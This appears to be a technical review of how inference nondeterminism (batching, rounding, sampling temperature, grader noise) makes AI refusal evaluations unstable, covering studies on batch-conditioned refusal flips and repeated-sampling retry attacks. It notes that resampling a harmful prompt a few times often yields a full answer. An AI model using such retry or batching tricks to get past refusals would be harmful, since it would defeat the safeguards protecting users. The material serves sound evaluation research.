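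How much a token's probability varies between runs also depends on the probability itself. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this variation whether or not the text changed. They put ten test questions, one at a time, into batches with other randomly chosen questions and ran each combination of settings 50 times, with four models, four types of GPU and batch sizes from 2 to 16. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely moved, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 moved noticeably and by similar amounts across that range. The pattern was nearly the same for every model and GPU, and in a separate comparison model size made little difference.

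The underlying scores varied by similar amounts at every probability. The difference comes from the formula given earlier for turning scores into probabilities. For two tokens at a temperature of 1, it depends only on the gap between their scores, z₁ − z₂:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)))

The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If the gap shifts by 0.125, a probability of 50% changes by about 3 percentage points, but a probability of 99% changes by about 0.12 percentage points.

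Fu and colleagues conclude that rounding will also have a real effect at temperatures above zero. Random sampling already makes answers differ there, so rounding matters mainly because it shifts the probabilities an evaluator is trying to estimate. They also suggest estimating a prompt's sensitivity from the token probabilities in a single run, which would avoid many repeat runs. A safety evaluator could use this to find prompts where the model is almost equally likely to open with an apology or with a compliant answer.

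The studies disagree about the effect of batch size. Fu and colleagues saw more variation in larger batches. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical size of the disturbance changed by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64. Their different methods may explain the disagreement. Fu and colleagues kept changing the other questions in the batch, and a larger batch has more of them to vary. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used texts of equal length and compared each batch with a solo run.

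### What repeatable answers cost

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so they can't use some of the shortcuts that keep a GPU busy. Nowrin reports that Thinking Machines' version of matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library. The slowdown for the whole system is larger, because normalization and attention also need new kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version and 34.35% for the version in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models.

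Another such program, vLLM, has a batch-invariant mode that developers can turn on with one setting. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the mode works on recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel chips, and vLLM has validated it for models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. In tests by Qi and colleagues, with batches of four requests and 64 tokens of output per request, the mode took 118% to 150% longer than standard vLLM, depending on the model and dataset. Splitting sums helps most with small batches, so this test was probably hard for kernels that can't adapt to batch size.

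The second remedy is higher precision. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty estimate that running everything in FP32 takes about twice the memory and computation. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each computation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, but it is slow because the GPU still has to read the converted 32-bit weights.

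LLM-42, a system that Gond and colleagues presented in 2026, verifies answers instead of slowing down every computation. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, the server generates tokens the fast way and periodically recomputes them with a fixed batch shape. If the two versions disagree, it discards the fast one from that point and continues from the verified text. Only requests that need a repeatable answer are checked, and the amount of extra computation depends on how often the server has to discard tokens. A related method, MarginGate, recomputes a token only when the top two scores are close. On the models that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty discuss, selective checking of this kind recomputes between 8% and 18.6% of tokens.

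Qi and colleagues' own method, BlockLock, keeps the shape of the batch constant instead of changing the kernels. In its main version, every batch has the same number of rows, and each prompt is padded to fill a row of fixed width. The protected request therefore goes through the same additions in the same order whatever the other requests in the batch contain. In the test where the batch-invariant mode more than doubled the time, this version took 5.4% to 6.9% longer than standard vLLM on average. Padding can add much more time when prompts vary in length, and one group of four requests from a realistic workload took 43.5% longer. The guarantee applies only to one combination of hardware, software and batch size. Qi and colleagues also haven't tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and the Qwen model in the Feynman experiment is one of these.

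None of the methods described so far guarantees the same answer on different types of GPU, so an outside evaluator, for example, might not be able to reproduce a developer's safety test on other hardware. Cooper and colleagues built ReproFuse to make answers match across GPU types. It does the additions in the model's linear layers, which account for most of the computation, in an order that depends only on the size of the problem, and it avoids the specialized GPU circuits whose rounding differs between generations. They compared three types of NVIDIA GPU on 12 combinations of model and test. In ordinary BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems got different text on at least one pair of GPUs. With LayerCast the figure was at most 0.51%. With ReproFuse it was zero in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in the other, one problem differed because of an attention kernel that ReproFuse doesn't replace.

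ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast. That doesn't make it faster than the ordinary BF16 computation that most servers use.

Cooper and colleagues also found variation that no kernel could fix. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt, so runs before and after midnight had different inputs. This made up to 37.6% of prompts appear to diverge between GPUs when they otherwise wouldn't have.

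The last remedy changes the model. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned small models to prefer their top token more clearly, so that rounding would change it less often. To the usual training loss they added a penalty whenever the gap between the top two scores, ℓ₁ − ℓ₂, was smaller than a margin m:

L = L_CE + λ · max(0, m − (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))

Here L_CE is the usual loss, which rewards predicting the right token, and λ is the weight of the penalty. They set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the disturbance they had measured, because the top score might fall by that much while the runner-up rises by the same amount.

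On grade-school mathematics problems, 38.1% of answers differed between solo runs and batches of 32, compared with 53.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points. The method adds nothing to the cost of serving the model, but it does not guarantee identical answers, because the model still has some near-ties and the largest disturbances are as large as before. The benefit also largely disappeared on other kinds of text. A more basic objection for a safety evaluation is that the fine-tuned model is no longer the system the evaluator set out to test.

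The published costs are hard to compare directly because they measure different things.

| Method | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines | About 20% | Speed lost in matrix multiplication alone |
| Batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines | 61.5% | Slowdown of the whole system |
| Batch-invariant kernels, SGLang | 34.35% | Slowdown of the whole system |
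| Batch-invariant kernels, vLLM | 118–150% | Extra time for four short requests, compared with standard vLLM |
| Full FP32 | About 2× | Memory and computation, compared with 16-bit formats |
| Selective verification | 8–18.6% | Share of tokens that the server recomputes |
| BlockLock, fixed rows | 5.4–6.9% | Average extra time for four short requests, compared with standard vLLM |
| ReproFuse | 1.17–3.1× faster | Total running time, compared with LayerCast |
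| Fine-tuning for wider margins | 2.9 points | Accuracy lost on mathematics problems |

An evaluator with an open-weight model and a few hundred prompts may be able to accept even a doubled running time. A company that serves millions of users has much more reason to object. Evaluators who test a commercial model through its public interface can't apply any of these methods themselves.

### The same wrong answer every time

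Adding numbers in a fixed order can still give an inaccurate sum. The exact sum of 1.0, 0.0016 and 0.0027 is 1.0043, which is slightly closer to the BF16 value 1.0078 than to 1.0. A BF16 kernel that always starts with 1.0 and adds the small numbers one at a time will return 1.0 on every run.

The same goes for whole answers. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty first tried a penalty that favored the correct token over its rivals. This made near-ties more common, because it often raised a low-ranked token almost level with the model's first choice. Favoring whichever token the model already preferred worked better, and they observe that determinism "does not depend on which token is correct". Their more repeatable model still got about two thirds of the mathematics problems wrong.

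In a safety evaluation, perfect repeatability can also hide how close a decision was. For the earlier prompt about cleaning products, "Sorry" only narrowly outscored "Mixing". With batch-invariant kernels and a temperature of zero, all 1,000 runs would open with "Sorry", and the evaluator would record a refusal rate of 100%. But at a temperature of 1, 38% of answers would open with "Mixing".

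## Refusals compared across batch sizes

The 80 answers about Richard Feynman differed in wording, but a safety evaluator would have given them all the same label. Rounding matters more when it changes whether the model refuses. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how often batching turns a refusal into an answer or the reverse. The paper, from an ICML workshop on hypothesis testing, condenses four experiments, labeled Studies A to D. The technical reports of Banterhearts, a research project on running language models, describe the same experiments in more detail.

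### Changing only the batch

Kadadekar keeps the model's weights and the prompts fixed and sets the temperature to zero. In the basic test, the model receives each prompt alone and then in batches of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and a program compares the labels. Because a temperature of zero removes random sampling, a changed answer must come from the way the server computed it. The models run without filters, so every refusal comes from the model itself.

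Comparing each prompt's results across batch sizes, which statisticians call pairing, shows changes that an average can hide. If ten prompts change from refusal to answer in a batch and ten others change from answer to refusal, the refusal rate stays the same even though 20 results changed.

Those flips may come from a general disturbance that affects refusals no more than other answers. To check, Kadadekar adds multiple-choice questions from two standard capability tests, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, as controls. If safety labels flip more often than capability labels under the same batching, safety behavior is more fragile than capability.

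The safety prompts test more than refusals. They include openly harmful requests (AdvBench), jailbreaks that disguise such requests, questions that test for social bias (BBQ), and questions that test whether the model repeats a popular misconception (TruthfulQA). The paper's appendix lists TruthfulQA with the capability controls, but the technical reports classify it as safety. The classification matters because TruthfulQA is the least stable set. Across seven models in Banterhearts' *Technical Report 141* (2026), batching flipped the label on 2.7% of TruthfulQA prompts, 0.8% of jailbreaks and 0.3% of AdvBench requests.

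### Seventeen real flips among 63

In Study A, two Llama models and one Qwen model, with 1 to 3 billion parameters each, produced 31,410 scored answers. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%, so safety behavior looked almost four times as fragile.

Sending eight requests at the same moment doesn't guarantee that the server computes them together. Kadadekar therefore repeated part of the test by sending a whole list of prompts in a single call, and 0.80% of safety labels changed. The two methods agreed 99.4% of the time, but labels change so rarely under either method that the two would agree about 99% of the time even if no prompt's label changed under both.

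*Technical Report 138 v2* (2026) describes a rerun on 187 prompts per model, chosen because they had flipped before or had scored close to a boundary. Safety labels changed in 1.68% of cases and capability labels in 0.42%. The ratio remained four to one, although choosing unstable prompts raised both rates.

However, most of the flips in Study A were not changes in behavior. A reviewer read 63 of the candidate flips and judged only 17 genuine. In one genuine flip, described in the appendices to the *Conclusive Report 138-143*, a Llama model declined to explain how to pick a lock when it received the prompt alone, but explained the basic technique when it received the prompt in a batch of eight.

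The other 46 came from the scorer, a program that looks for about 15 patterns such as "I cannot" or "I won't". It always gives the same text the same label, but batching changes the text. If "I won't do that" becomes "That's dangerous and illegal", the model has still refused, but the scorer finds no match and records an answer. An early version of the scorer also missed "can't" when a model used a curly apostrophe, so it counted the refusal as an answer. This produced five false flips, all from one AdvBench prompt and all apparently in the unsafe direction.

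Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026) multiplies an automated flip rate of 0.6% by the 27% of candidate flips (17 of 63) that were genuine, which gives a corrected rate of about 0.16%. Because the sample is small, the report gives a range of 0.10% to 0.24%. Starting from the paper's 0.51% would give 0.14%. Either way, the correction removes the fourfold difference between the safety and capability rates, leaving them about the same.

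The capability controls ran on the same server as the safety prompts, so they could show that batching disturbed the model's answers in general. They couldn't show that the safety scorer was too sensitive to wording, because they used a different scorer. A program checks multiple-choice answers by extracting a letter and comparing it with the key. Rewording an explanation rarely changes the letter, but a refusal is free text, so rewording it can easily change its label.

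The corrected rate also has weaknesses. Only one person reviewed the candidates, and some verdicts are debatable. In one example of a scoring error from the appendices, the model refuses to explain how to make explosives when given the prompt alone. In a batch, it calls explosives dangerous and illegal, then continues with "The chemistry involved includes". The appendices classify both answers as refusals, but another reviewer might call the batched one a partial answer. The Conclusive Report is also unclear about the sample, because it says the reviewer judged 44 candidates but gives a result for 63.

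The reviewer saw only pairs of answers that the scorer had labeled differently. Suppose a model refused a prompt when it ran alone but gave harmful instructions when it ran in a batch, and began them with "I cannot recommend this". The scorer would have recorded two refusals, and the reviewer would not have seen the pair. The review removed false flips without looking for missed ones, so the true rate could be higher than 0.16%. An evaluator could estimate how many flips were missed by also reading a random sample of pairs in which the text changed but the label didn't.

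### Fifteen models and no general skew

Study B tested whether the difference between safety and capability flip rates would appear in other models. In the first seven, safety labels flipped slightly more often than capability labels, at 0.63% against 0.47%. In the next eight, safety labels flipped less often, at 0.85% against 1.09%. Pooled across all 15 models, the rates were 0.75% for safety and 0.80% for capability. From Study A alone, Kadadekar might have reported a general weakness in safety training that most of these models don't have.

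The effect of batching differed widely between models. It flipped 2.39% of safety labels for Microsoft's phi-2 and none for TinyLlama. A model that rarely refuses can have a low flip rate without being robust, because it has few refusals that batching could change. SmolLM2, for example, refused only 25 prompts without batching.

How developers trained a model's behavior didn't predict its flip rate. An earlier analysis had found a link (p = 0.008), but it included only one model for three of the four training methods, so it couldn't separate the effect of the method from the peculiarities of the model. With at least three models per method, the link was no longer significant (p = 0.942).

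The best predictor of the safety flip rate was output instability, the share of prompts for which batching changes the text at all. The correlation between the two was 0.909 across the 15 models, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.97. The model's refusal rate had almost no predictive value (r = 0.028). The table gives Banterhearts' figures for the first seven models. The last two columns count the flips that had a clear direction.

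| Model | Texts changed | Safety labels flipped | Flips to unsafe | Flips to safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 25.0% | 1.11% | 3 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.9% | 0.68% | 10 | 6 |
| StableLM 2 Zephyr | 13.3% | 0.38% | 4 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.9% | 0.43% | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.4% | 0.98% | 4 | 18 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 7.5% | 0.38% | 4 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.1% | 0.47% | 0 | 11 |

Output instability is easy to measure, because comparing two texts for equality requires no scorer. Banterhearts suggests watching a model more closely if batching changes over 15% of its texts. This screen would miss some cases. Batching changed fewer texts for Qwen2.5-1.5B than for StableLM but flipped more than twice as many safety labels, and among these seven models alone the correlation between changed texts and flipped labels is only about 0.66.

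Some correlation is inevitable, because at temperature zero a label can't flip unless the text changes. The scorer probably strengthens this correlation. Study B used only pattern matching, with no human review, and such a scorer can mislabel a refusal each time it is reworded. A model that often rewords its refusals would therefore seem to flip often, even if it never gave a harmful answer.

Batch size itself made little difference. Across the seven models, 88.0% of texts were unchanged in batches of two and 87.9% in batches of 32. An evaluator who tests prompts only one at a time can't assume that a lightly loaded server will behave the same way.

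### Other people's prompts

Another worry is that an attacker could flood a shared server with jailbreaks, which might weaken the model's refusals to other users in the same batch. Study C tested this by sending each of 468 safety prompts to the three small models, first alone and then alongside seven other prompts. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 143* (2026) gives the number of flips from the solo answer for each kind of accompanying prompts, totaled across the three models.

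| The other seven prompts | Flips to unsafe | Flips to safe |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 8 | 1 |
| Jailbreaks | 9 | 1 |
| Four benign, three jailbreaks | 11 | 1 |
| Prompts that models usually refuse | 8 | 3 |

Whether the other prompts in a batch were benign or jailbreaks made no visible difference. Between the benign and jailbreak batches, four labels moved toward unsafe and three toward safe. Kadadekar reports no aggregate effect, but the test had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4.7 percentage points and would often miss smaller ones.

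The server may not have batched the prompts as Kadadekar intended. It controls which requests are computed together, and the researchers could confirm the intended grouping in only 22.1% of 11,151 cases. If all the other prompts ran alone, a true effect of 10 points would have appeared as 2.2 points in the results, and only an effect of about 21 points would have reached 4.7. A null result is weaker evidence about batching when fewer of the prompts shared a batch, so the Conclusive Report is wrong to argue that an effect absent at 22.1% would probably be absent at 100% too.

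Kadadekar also reports that 28 of the 31 directional flips in the first three rows of the table were unsafe. Adding the fourth row makes it 36 of 42. Banterhearts added the test of direction only after withdrawing an earlier version of the report, which had presented the findings as a clear null result and left out the imbalance.

This imbalance doesn't fit well with the claim of no aggregate effect. The standard paired test for a change in refusals uses only the prompts whose labels flipped and measures whether the flips went mostly one way, so it is the same as the test for direction. It detected no change in any single model, where each comparison had at most six flips, but it did detect one when Banterhearts pooled the models. The 4.7-point figure matches the formula for two separate groups of prompts, which ignores the pairing and so understates the test's sensitivity. For the batches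 with four benign prompts and three jailbreaks, Banterhearts' own paired interval for the fall in the safety score is about 0.4 to 1.2 points. Batching apparently did make these models slightly less safe in this experiment, regardless of which other prompts were in the batch.

Some of the 31 flips are also not independent, because one borderline prompt can flip in all three kinds of batch and be counted three times. The published comparisons between batches imply that the flips came from 15 to 19 combinations of model and prompt, two of which moved toward safe. The imbalance is still striking, but it is based on very few prompts.

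The direction of the flips also reversed elsewhere. In Study B, 159 flips went toward safe and 81 toward unsafe. In the table of seven models, the same three small models used in Study C had 36 flips toward safe and 7 toward unsafe, which counts against the suggestion in Banterhearts that small models lean toward unsafe and larger ones don't.

More likely, the direction of a flip depends on how the model responds to the prompt alone. A borderline prompt that it refuses alone can only flip toward unsafe, and one that it answers alone can only flip toward safe. Study C ran on a laptop GPU and Study B on a much larger one, and when refusing and answering are nearly tied, a different GPU can change which one the model does. The same prompt could then add several unsafe flips to one study and several safe flips to the other. This is a reason to be wary of any claim that batching generally makes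 models more or less safe.

### Removing the suspected cause

Studies A to C show that labels sometimes change when the batch changes, but not which part of the system causes this. Study D tested the main suspected cause, the kernels whose order of addition depends on the batch. Kadadekar took 55 cases (44 safety and 11 capability) in which a label had flipped in Study A, each a particular prompt, model and batch size. Kadadekar ran each prompt alone and in a reconstruction of its original batch, first on standard vLLM and then with vLLM's batch-invariant mode on.

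On standard vLLM, 22 of the 55 labels flipped and 25 texts changed. In batch-invariant mode, no labels or texts changed. If the mode made no difference, a label that flipped in only one mode would be equally likely to have flipped in either. The chance of all 22 flipping in the same mode would then be 2 × 0.5²², or about one in two million.

A removal test like this gives stronger evidence than a correlation because it removes one possible cause and leaves the others in place. The prompts, neighboring requests, weights, scorer and GPU were the same in both modes. If jailbreaks in the batch had influenced their neighbors through some other route, or if the scorer had been inconsistent, the flips should have continued after the kernels changed. Study D applied to safety labels the same logic that He and colleagues had used on the Feynman prompt.

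Banterhearts' *Technical Report 138 Study D Addendum* (2026) lists results that would have counted against the kernels, such as a similar number of flips in both modes, or text that kept changing while the labels stayed fixed, which would have pointed to the scorer. The test would also have failed if standard vLLM had reproduced none of the original flips, because there would have been none for the kernels to remove. The server's startup log showed that the batch-invariant kernels had loaded, so the count of zero flips didn't come from an ignored setting.

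vLLM's batch-invariant mode replaces the kernels for attention and other operations and also disables some optimizations, so the test can trace a difference to this group of changes but not to a single operation. Separating them would take further runs, with one replacement at a time.

Study D also lacks a second solo run on standard vLLM, which would have been a useful control. In Qi and colleagues' tests on the same type of GPU, an H100, one attention kernel made even solo runs differ. If something similar happened in Study D, some of the 22 labels might also have flipped between two solo runs, and batch-invariant mode could have removed that variation too. The test is strong evidence that the standard kernels were involved, but it doesn't prove that batching caused every flip.

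### What selection does to the rate

Kadadekar chose cases that had already flipped, so the 40% rate (22 of 55) doesn't mean that batching flips 40% of all labels. Suppose an evaluator tests 10,000 prompts and 50 flip. If the evaluator reruns only those 50 and 20 flip again, the rate among the selected prompts is 40%, even though batching flipped only 0.5% of the full set. The rerun also misses any of the other 9,950 prompts that would have flipped the second time.

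This selection is sensible for the removal test, because 55 random prompts would probably have produced no flips in either mode and revealed nothing about the cause. The comparison between the modes is fair in that both used the same cases, but it covers only prompts that were unstable on standard kernels.

Selection also explains part of the drop from 55 flips to 22 on standard vLLM, because cases chosen for an unusual result tend to look more ordinary the second time. The move from a laptop GPU to an H100 changed the rounding too. Only 15 of the 22 flipped in their original direction. Seeing fewer flips when rerunning only the prompts that flipped before therefore doesn't show that a repair worked. A fair check would run the same prompts on the old and new versions on the same day, as Study D did with its two modes.

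The 22 flips provide little evidence about refusals themselves. Ten were on bias questions, eight on TruthfulQA and four on jailbreaks. None was on an openly harmful request, because no AdvBench prompts remained among the candidates after the correction for curly apostrophes. No human reviewed the flips. The 25 changed texts show that the kernels altered what the models wrote, but nobody knows how many of the label flips were real changes in behavior.

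### Small models and no random draws

Most of the evidence comes from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Banterhearts also tested three models with 7 to 15 billion, but they are not among the 15 in the pooled results. Larger models may separate refusals from answers more clearly or write longer answers with more places to diverge, so their rates could be higher or lower. Study D covers one version of vLLM on one type of GPU, and none of the studies tested a model spread across several GPUs, as large commercial models usually are.

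Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the batch size and kernels that users will get, but doesn't advise against batching. Other serving choices can matter much more. Quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits, cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on 55 harmful prompts from 80% at roughly 8 bits per weight to 20% at roughly 2 bits. A team with time for only one comparison should probably compare quantization levels.

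The method is restricted to temperature zero, where one solo run and one batched run are enough to find a flip. With random sampling, the same comparison would be misleading. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 52% of the time when it is run alone and 50% of the time when it is run in a batch. One run in each condition would give different results half the time, almost entirely because of the random draws. To have an 80% chance of detecting the two-point difference, an evaluator would need about 9,800 runs in each condition.

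## 876 harmful prompts asked under 20 sampling settings

Kadadekar kept the temperature at zero, but chat products usually sample their answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often repeated sampling changes the verdict.

Larsen took 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, and sent them to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), for a total of 70,080 answers. The models ran without filters, so every refusal came from the model itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku graded all the answers as refusals, partial answers or full answers, and Llama 3.1 70B also graded the answers from two of the models as a check. In October 2026 Larsen published a revision that changed several results and corrected the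 source of the prompts, so the first version gives different figures.

### The Safety Stability Index

To describe how consistently a model treats one prompt, Larsen defines a Safety Stability Index:

SSI(p) = max_c n_c / N

Here N is the number of answers to prompt p, and n_c is the number with label c. The index is the share of answers with the most common label. One request for copyrighted material received 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. A prompt whose answers all have the same label scores 1. With 20 answers and three labels, the lowest possible score is 7/20, or 0.35. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if it scores below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of its 20 answers share a label.

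An unsafe model can get a high score, because a model that gives full instructions all 20 times scores 1, just like a model that always refuses. The index also makes rare failures look minor. If a model refuses a prompt 19 times and answers it in full once, the prompt scores 0.95 and counts as stable. But if a thousand users each sent that prompt once, about 50 of them would get the instructions. The flip rate does count this prompt, but gives it the same weight as a prompt that the model refuses ten times and answers ten times.

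### Flip rates by model and temperature

The table gives the results for each model over all 20 settings, with Claude as the grader.

| Model | Mean index | Prompts that flipped | Prompts below 0.8 | Answers that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 6.7% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 10.4% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 11.8% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 12.0% | 81.3% |

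Of the four models, Gemma was the most consistent and refused least often, while Qwen 3 had the highest flip rate and refused most often. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a model can refuse often and still be inconsistent.

These flip rates mix the effect of repeating a prompt with the effect of changing the temperature. If a model always refused a prompt at temperature 0 and always answered it at 1.0, the prompt would count as flipped even though the repeats at each setting agreed. Larsen also calculated flip rates separately for each temperature, over its five seeds. Averaged over the models, 7.8% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at 1.0.

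Five-run and 20-run flip rates aren't directly comparable, because more runs give a prompt more chances to flip. If a model answers a prompt 5% of the time, it has a 23% chance of answering at least once in five runs and a 64% chance in 20. Running each prompt 100 times would probably produce higher flip rates for the same four models.

At temperature zero the seed has no effect, so Larsen's five seeds are just five repeats, and any flip must come from the serving stack or the grader. Even so, the 7.8% flip rate is far above the rate of about 0.5% that Kadadekar found when comparing solo and batched runs. Part of the gap is probably because Kadadekar compared two answers at a time, while Larsen compared five. Larsen's prompts also include many on which models tend to give inconsistent answers.

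### Song lyrics and partial answers

Most of those prompts ask for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics or passages from books. Larsen counts 112 copyright requests and classifies 89.3% of them (100 prompts) as unstable. A model can decline such a request, quote a few lines or write out the whole text, and small differences in sampling can change which it does. Results would probably have been much steadier on a test set without these requests. An evaluator mainly worried about poisons or weapons should calculate the flip rate separately for prompts on those topics.

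The number of labels matters too. Many benchmarks use only two, safe and unsafe, so Larsen rescored the answers both ways.

| Scoring | Mean index | Prompts that flipped | Prompts below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels | 0.946 | 24.9% | 10.2% |
| Partial answers count as full answers | 0.968 | 17.8% | 5.3% |
| Partial answers count as refusals | 0.976 | 11.4% | 4.8% |

The copyright request with an index of 0.55 would score 0.90 if its partial answers counted as full answers and 0.65 if they counted as refusals, so whether this prompt is stable depends on the scoring rule.

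The three flip rates also show how far the labels moved. Counting partial answers as full answers removes the prompts that varied only between partial and full, which are 24.9 − 17.8 = 7.1% of the total. Counting them as refusals removes the prompts that varied only between refusal and partial, which are 24.9 − 11.4 = 13.5%. That leaves 4.3%, or about 38 of the 876 prompts per model, that a model sometimes refused outright and sometimes answered in full. Most people would worry about this kind of flip, which accounts for about a sixth of the 24.9% headline rate.

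By the same calculation, an attacker would probably need more tries than Larsen estimates to get a full answer to a prompt that the model does refuse. Larsen's estimate covers the 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced at least one full answer. The median was 2 tries, and five were enough for 69% of the combinations. Larsen concludes that even prompts that a model usually refuses are open to this attack. But 4.3% of the 3,504 combinations is only about 150, so in roughly two thirds of the 454 cases the model never refused outright.

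### Identical answers with different labels

Some of the flips come from the grader. Claude and Llama 70B gave the same label to 89.1% of the 35,005 answers that both graded. This overstates how well the graders agree, because most of the answers were refusals, and two graders who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would agree 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.62. The largest group of disagreements was 1,580 answers that Llama 70B labeled as refusals and Claude labeled as partial answers. More worryingly, of the 2,915 answers that Claude labeled as full answers, Llama 70B labeled 940 as refusals.

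When Larsen kept only the answers on which the graders agreed, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating the difference as grader noise. Graders tend to disagree about borderline answers, so removing those answers also removes some real variation in the models' behavior.

At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave byte-for-byte identical answers under all five seeds for 643 prompts (73.4%), and Qwen 2.5 did so for 154 (17.6%). If the labels on five identical answers differ, the difference can't come from the model that wrote them. Claude gave mixed labels for 1 of the 643 Llama prompts and 9 of the 154 Qwen prompts. It ran at its default temperature of 1.0, so its labels were randomly sampled.

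Qwen 2.5 had 81 flips at temperature zero, and the grader caused at least nine of them. The true number is probably higher, because this method can't detect grader noise on prompts whose answers differed even slightly. If Claude gave mixed labels at the same rate (5.8%) on all 876 prompts, it would produce about 51 flips without any change in the model's behavior. This estimate is rough. With only nine cases, anything from about 27 to 94 is plausible, and answers that never change may be unusually easy or hard to grade. Still, it suggests that a good part of the flakiness Larsen measured for Qwen at temperature zero could come from the grader rather than the model.

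The rate for Llama was much lower, at 0.2%, so an evaluator can't measure a grader's noise on one model's answers and assume it applies to another's. Larsen couldn't run the check on Gemma or Qwen 3.

### One, three, five or ten samples

Larsen also tested how many answers per prompt an evaluator needs. For each prompt, Larsen drew a few of Llama 3.1 8B's 20 answers at random and compared their most common label with the most common label among all 20. The first results column in the table shows this test. The other columns show the same test within a single temperature, using the most common label among the five answers at that temperature as the reference. Llama 70B graded the answers in every test.

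| Answers drawn | All temperatures | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 97.8% | – | – | – | – |
| 20 | 100% | – | – | – | – |

Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, which gives 95% agreement across all temperatures, and ten or more for decisions about deployment.

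These percentages are too high because the samples are drawn from the same answers used as the ground truth. Agreement therefore reaches 100% at 20 answers, or at five within one temperature, however much the model's answers vary. Suppose a model refuses a prompt half the time and answers it half the time. The majority of three answers drawn from a set of five will match the majority of that set 81% of the time, because the three are part of the set, whereas the majority of three new answers would match it only 50% of the time. A fair test would compare each sample with a separate set of answers.

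Prompts that never flip also push the average up. On Claude's labels, about 73% of Llama's prompts got the same verdict in all 20 runs, so any sample size gets them right. If the errors all fall on the other 27%, a single answer gives the wrong majority label for more than a quarter of the prompts where there is any doubt. (This is only approximate, since the sampling test used the other grader.)

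A more basic problem for anyone who wants a refusal rate is that a prompt's majority label doesn't show how often the model refuses it. If a model refuses in 12 of 20 runs, the majority label is "refused", and a large enough sample will nearly always recover it. But the label doesn't show that the model did something else in 40% of runs. A sample of three can't measure that 40% well, since it can only produce refusal rates of 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. If the model answers a prompt once in 20 runs, a single sample will match the majority label 95% of the time and miss the failure whenever it does. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) collected 100 answers for each combination of prompt and temperature. It found harmful answers at every temperature and warns that three or fewer samples can't establish that a model is free of failures.

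However, unstable labels don't always make the overall rate unstable. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated a test of encoded harmful prompts four to eight times per model at temperature zero. Only 12% to 58% of answers were identical, and 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts flipped. The flips in opposite directions nearly canceled, and the main summary score moved by only 0.01 to 0.06. An evaluator can therefore tolerate some label flips if they only need an average, but not if they need to know which prompts are dangerous.

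### The dispute over temperature zero

Larsen's table gives a good reason to test at temperature zero. At that setting, a single answer matched the majority of five for 98.7% of prompts, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Larsen also advises developers to use low temperatures in safety-critical products. Zero is the right test setting for a product that runs at zero, so the dispute is about products that run at higher temperatures.

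Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that testing such products at temperature zero creates an "illusion of robustness". If the model refuses at temperature zero, the measured risk is zero, even if it would answer harmfully in 1% of sampled runs. At that rate, a user who pressed "regenerate" to get 16 answers would have a 15% chance of seeing a harmful one, by the same formula as for retries.

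The logic is sound, but the paper's numbers are weak evidence for the size of the effect. Joshi and colleagues report that attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeed 6% of the time at temperature zero and 32% with sampling. The table's caption describes the pattern as coming from "our simulations", so it is unclear how much of the table reflects real answers from the models. The comparison also changes both the temperature and the number of answers per prompt. The 6% is based on one answer per prompt, while the 32% counts a prompt as a success if any of eight sampled answers is harmful. If every prompt that looked safe at temperature zero had just a 4% chance of a harmful answer per draw, eight draws would be enough to produce the 32%. The extra draws could therefore explain most of the gap. Comparing one answer at temperature zero with one sampled answer would isolate the effect of temperature.

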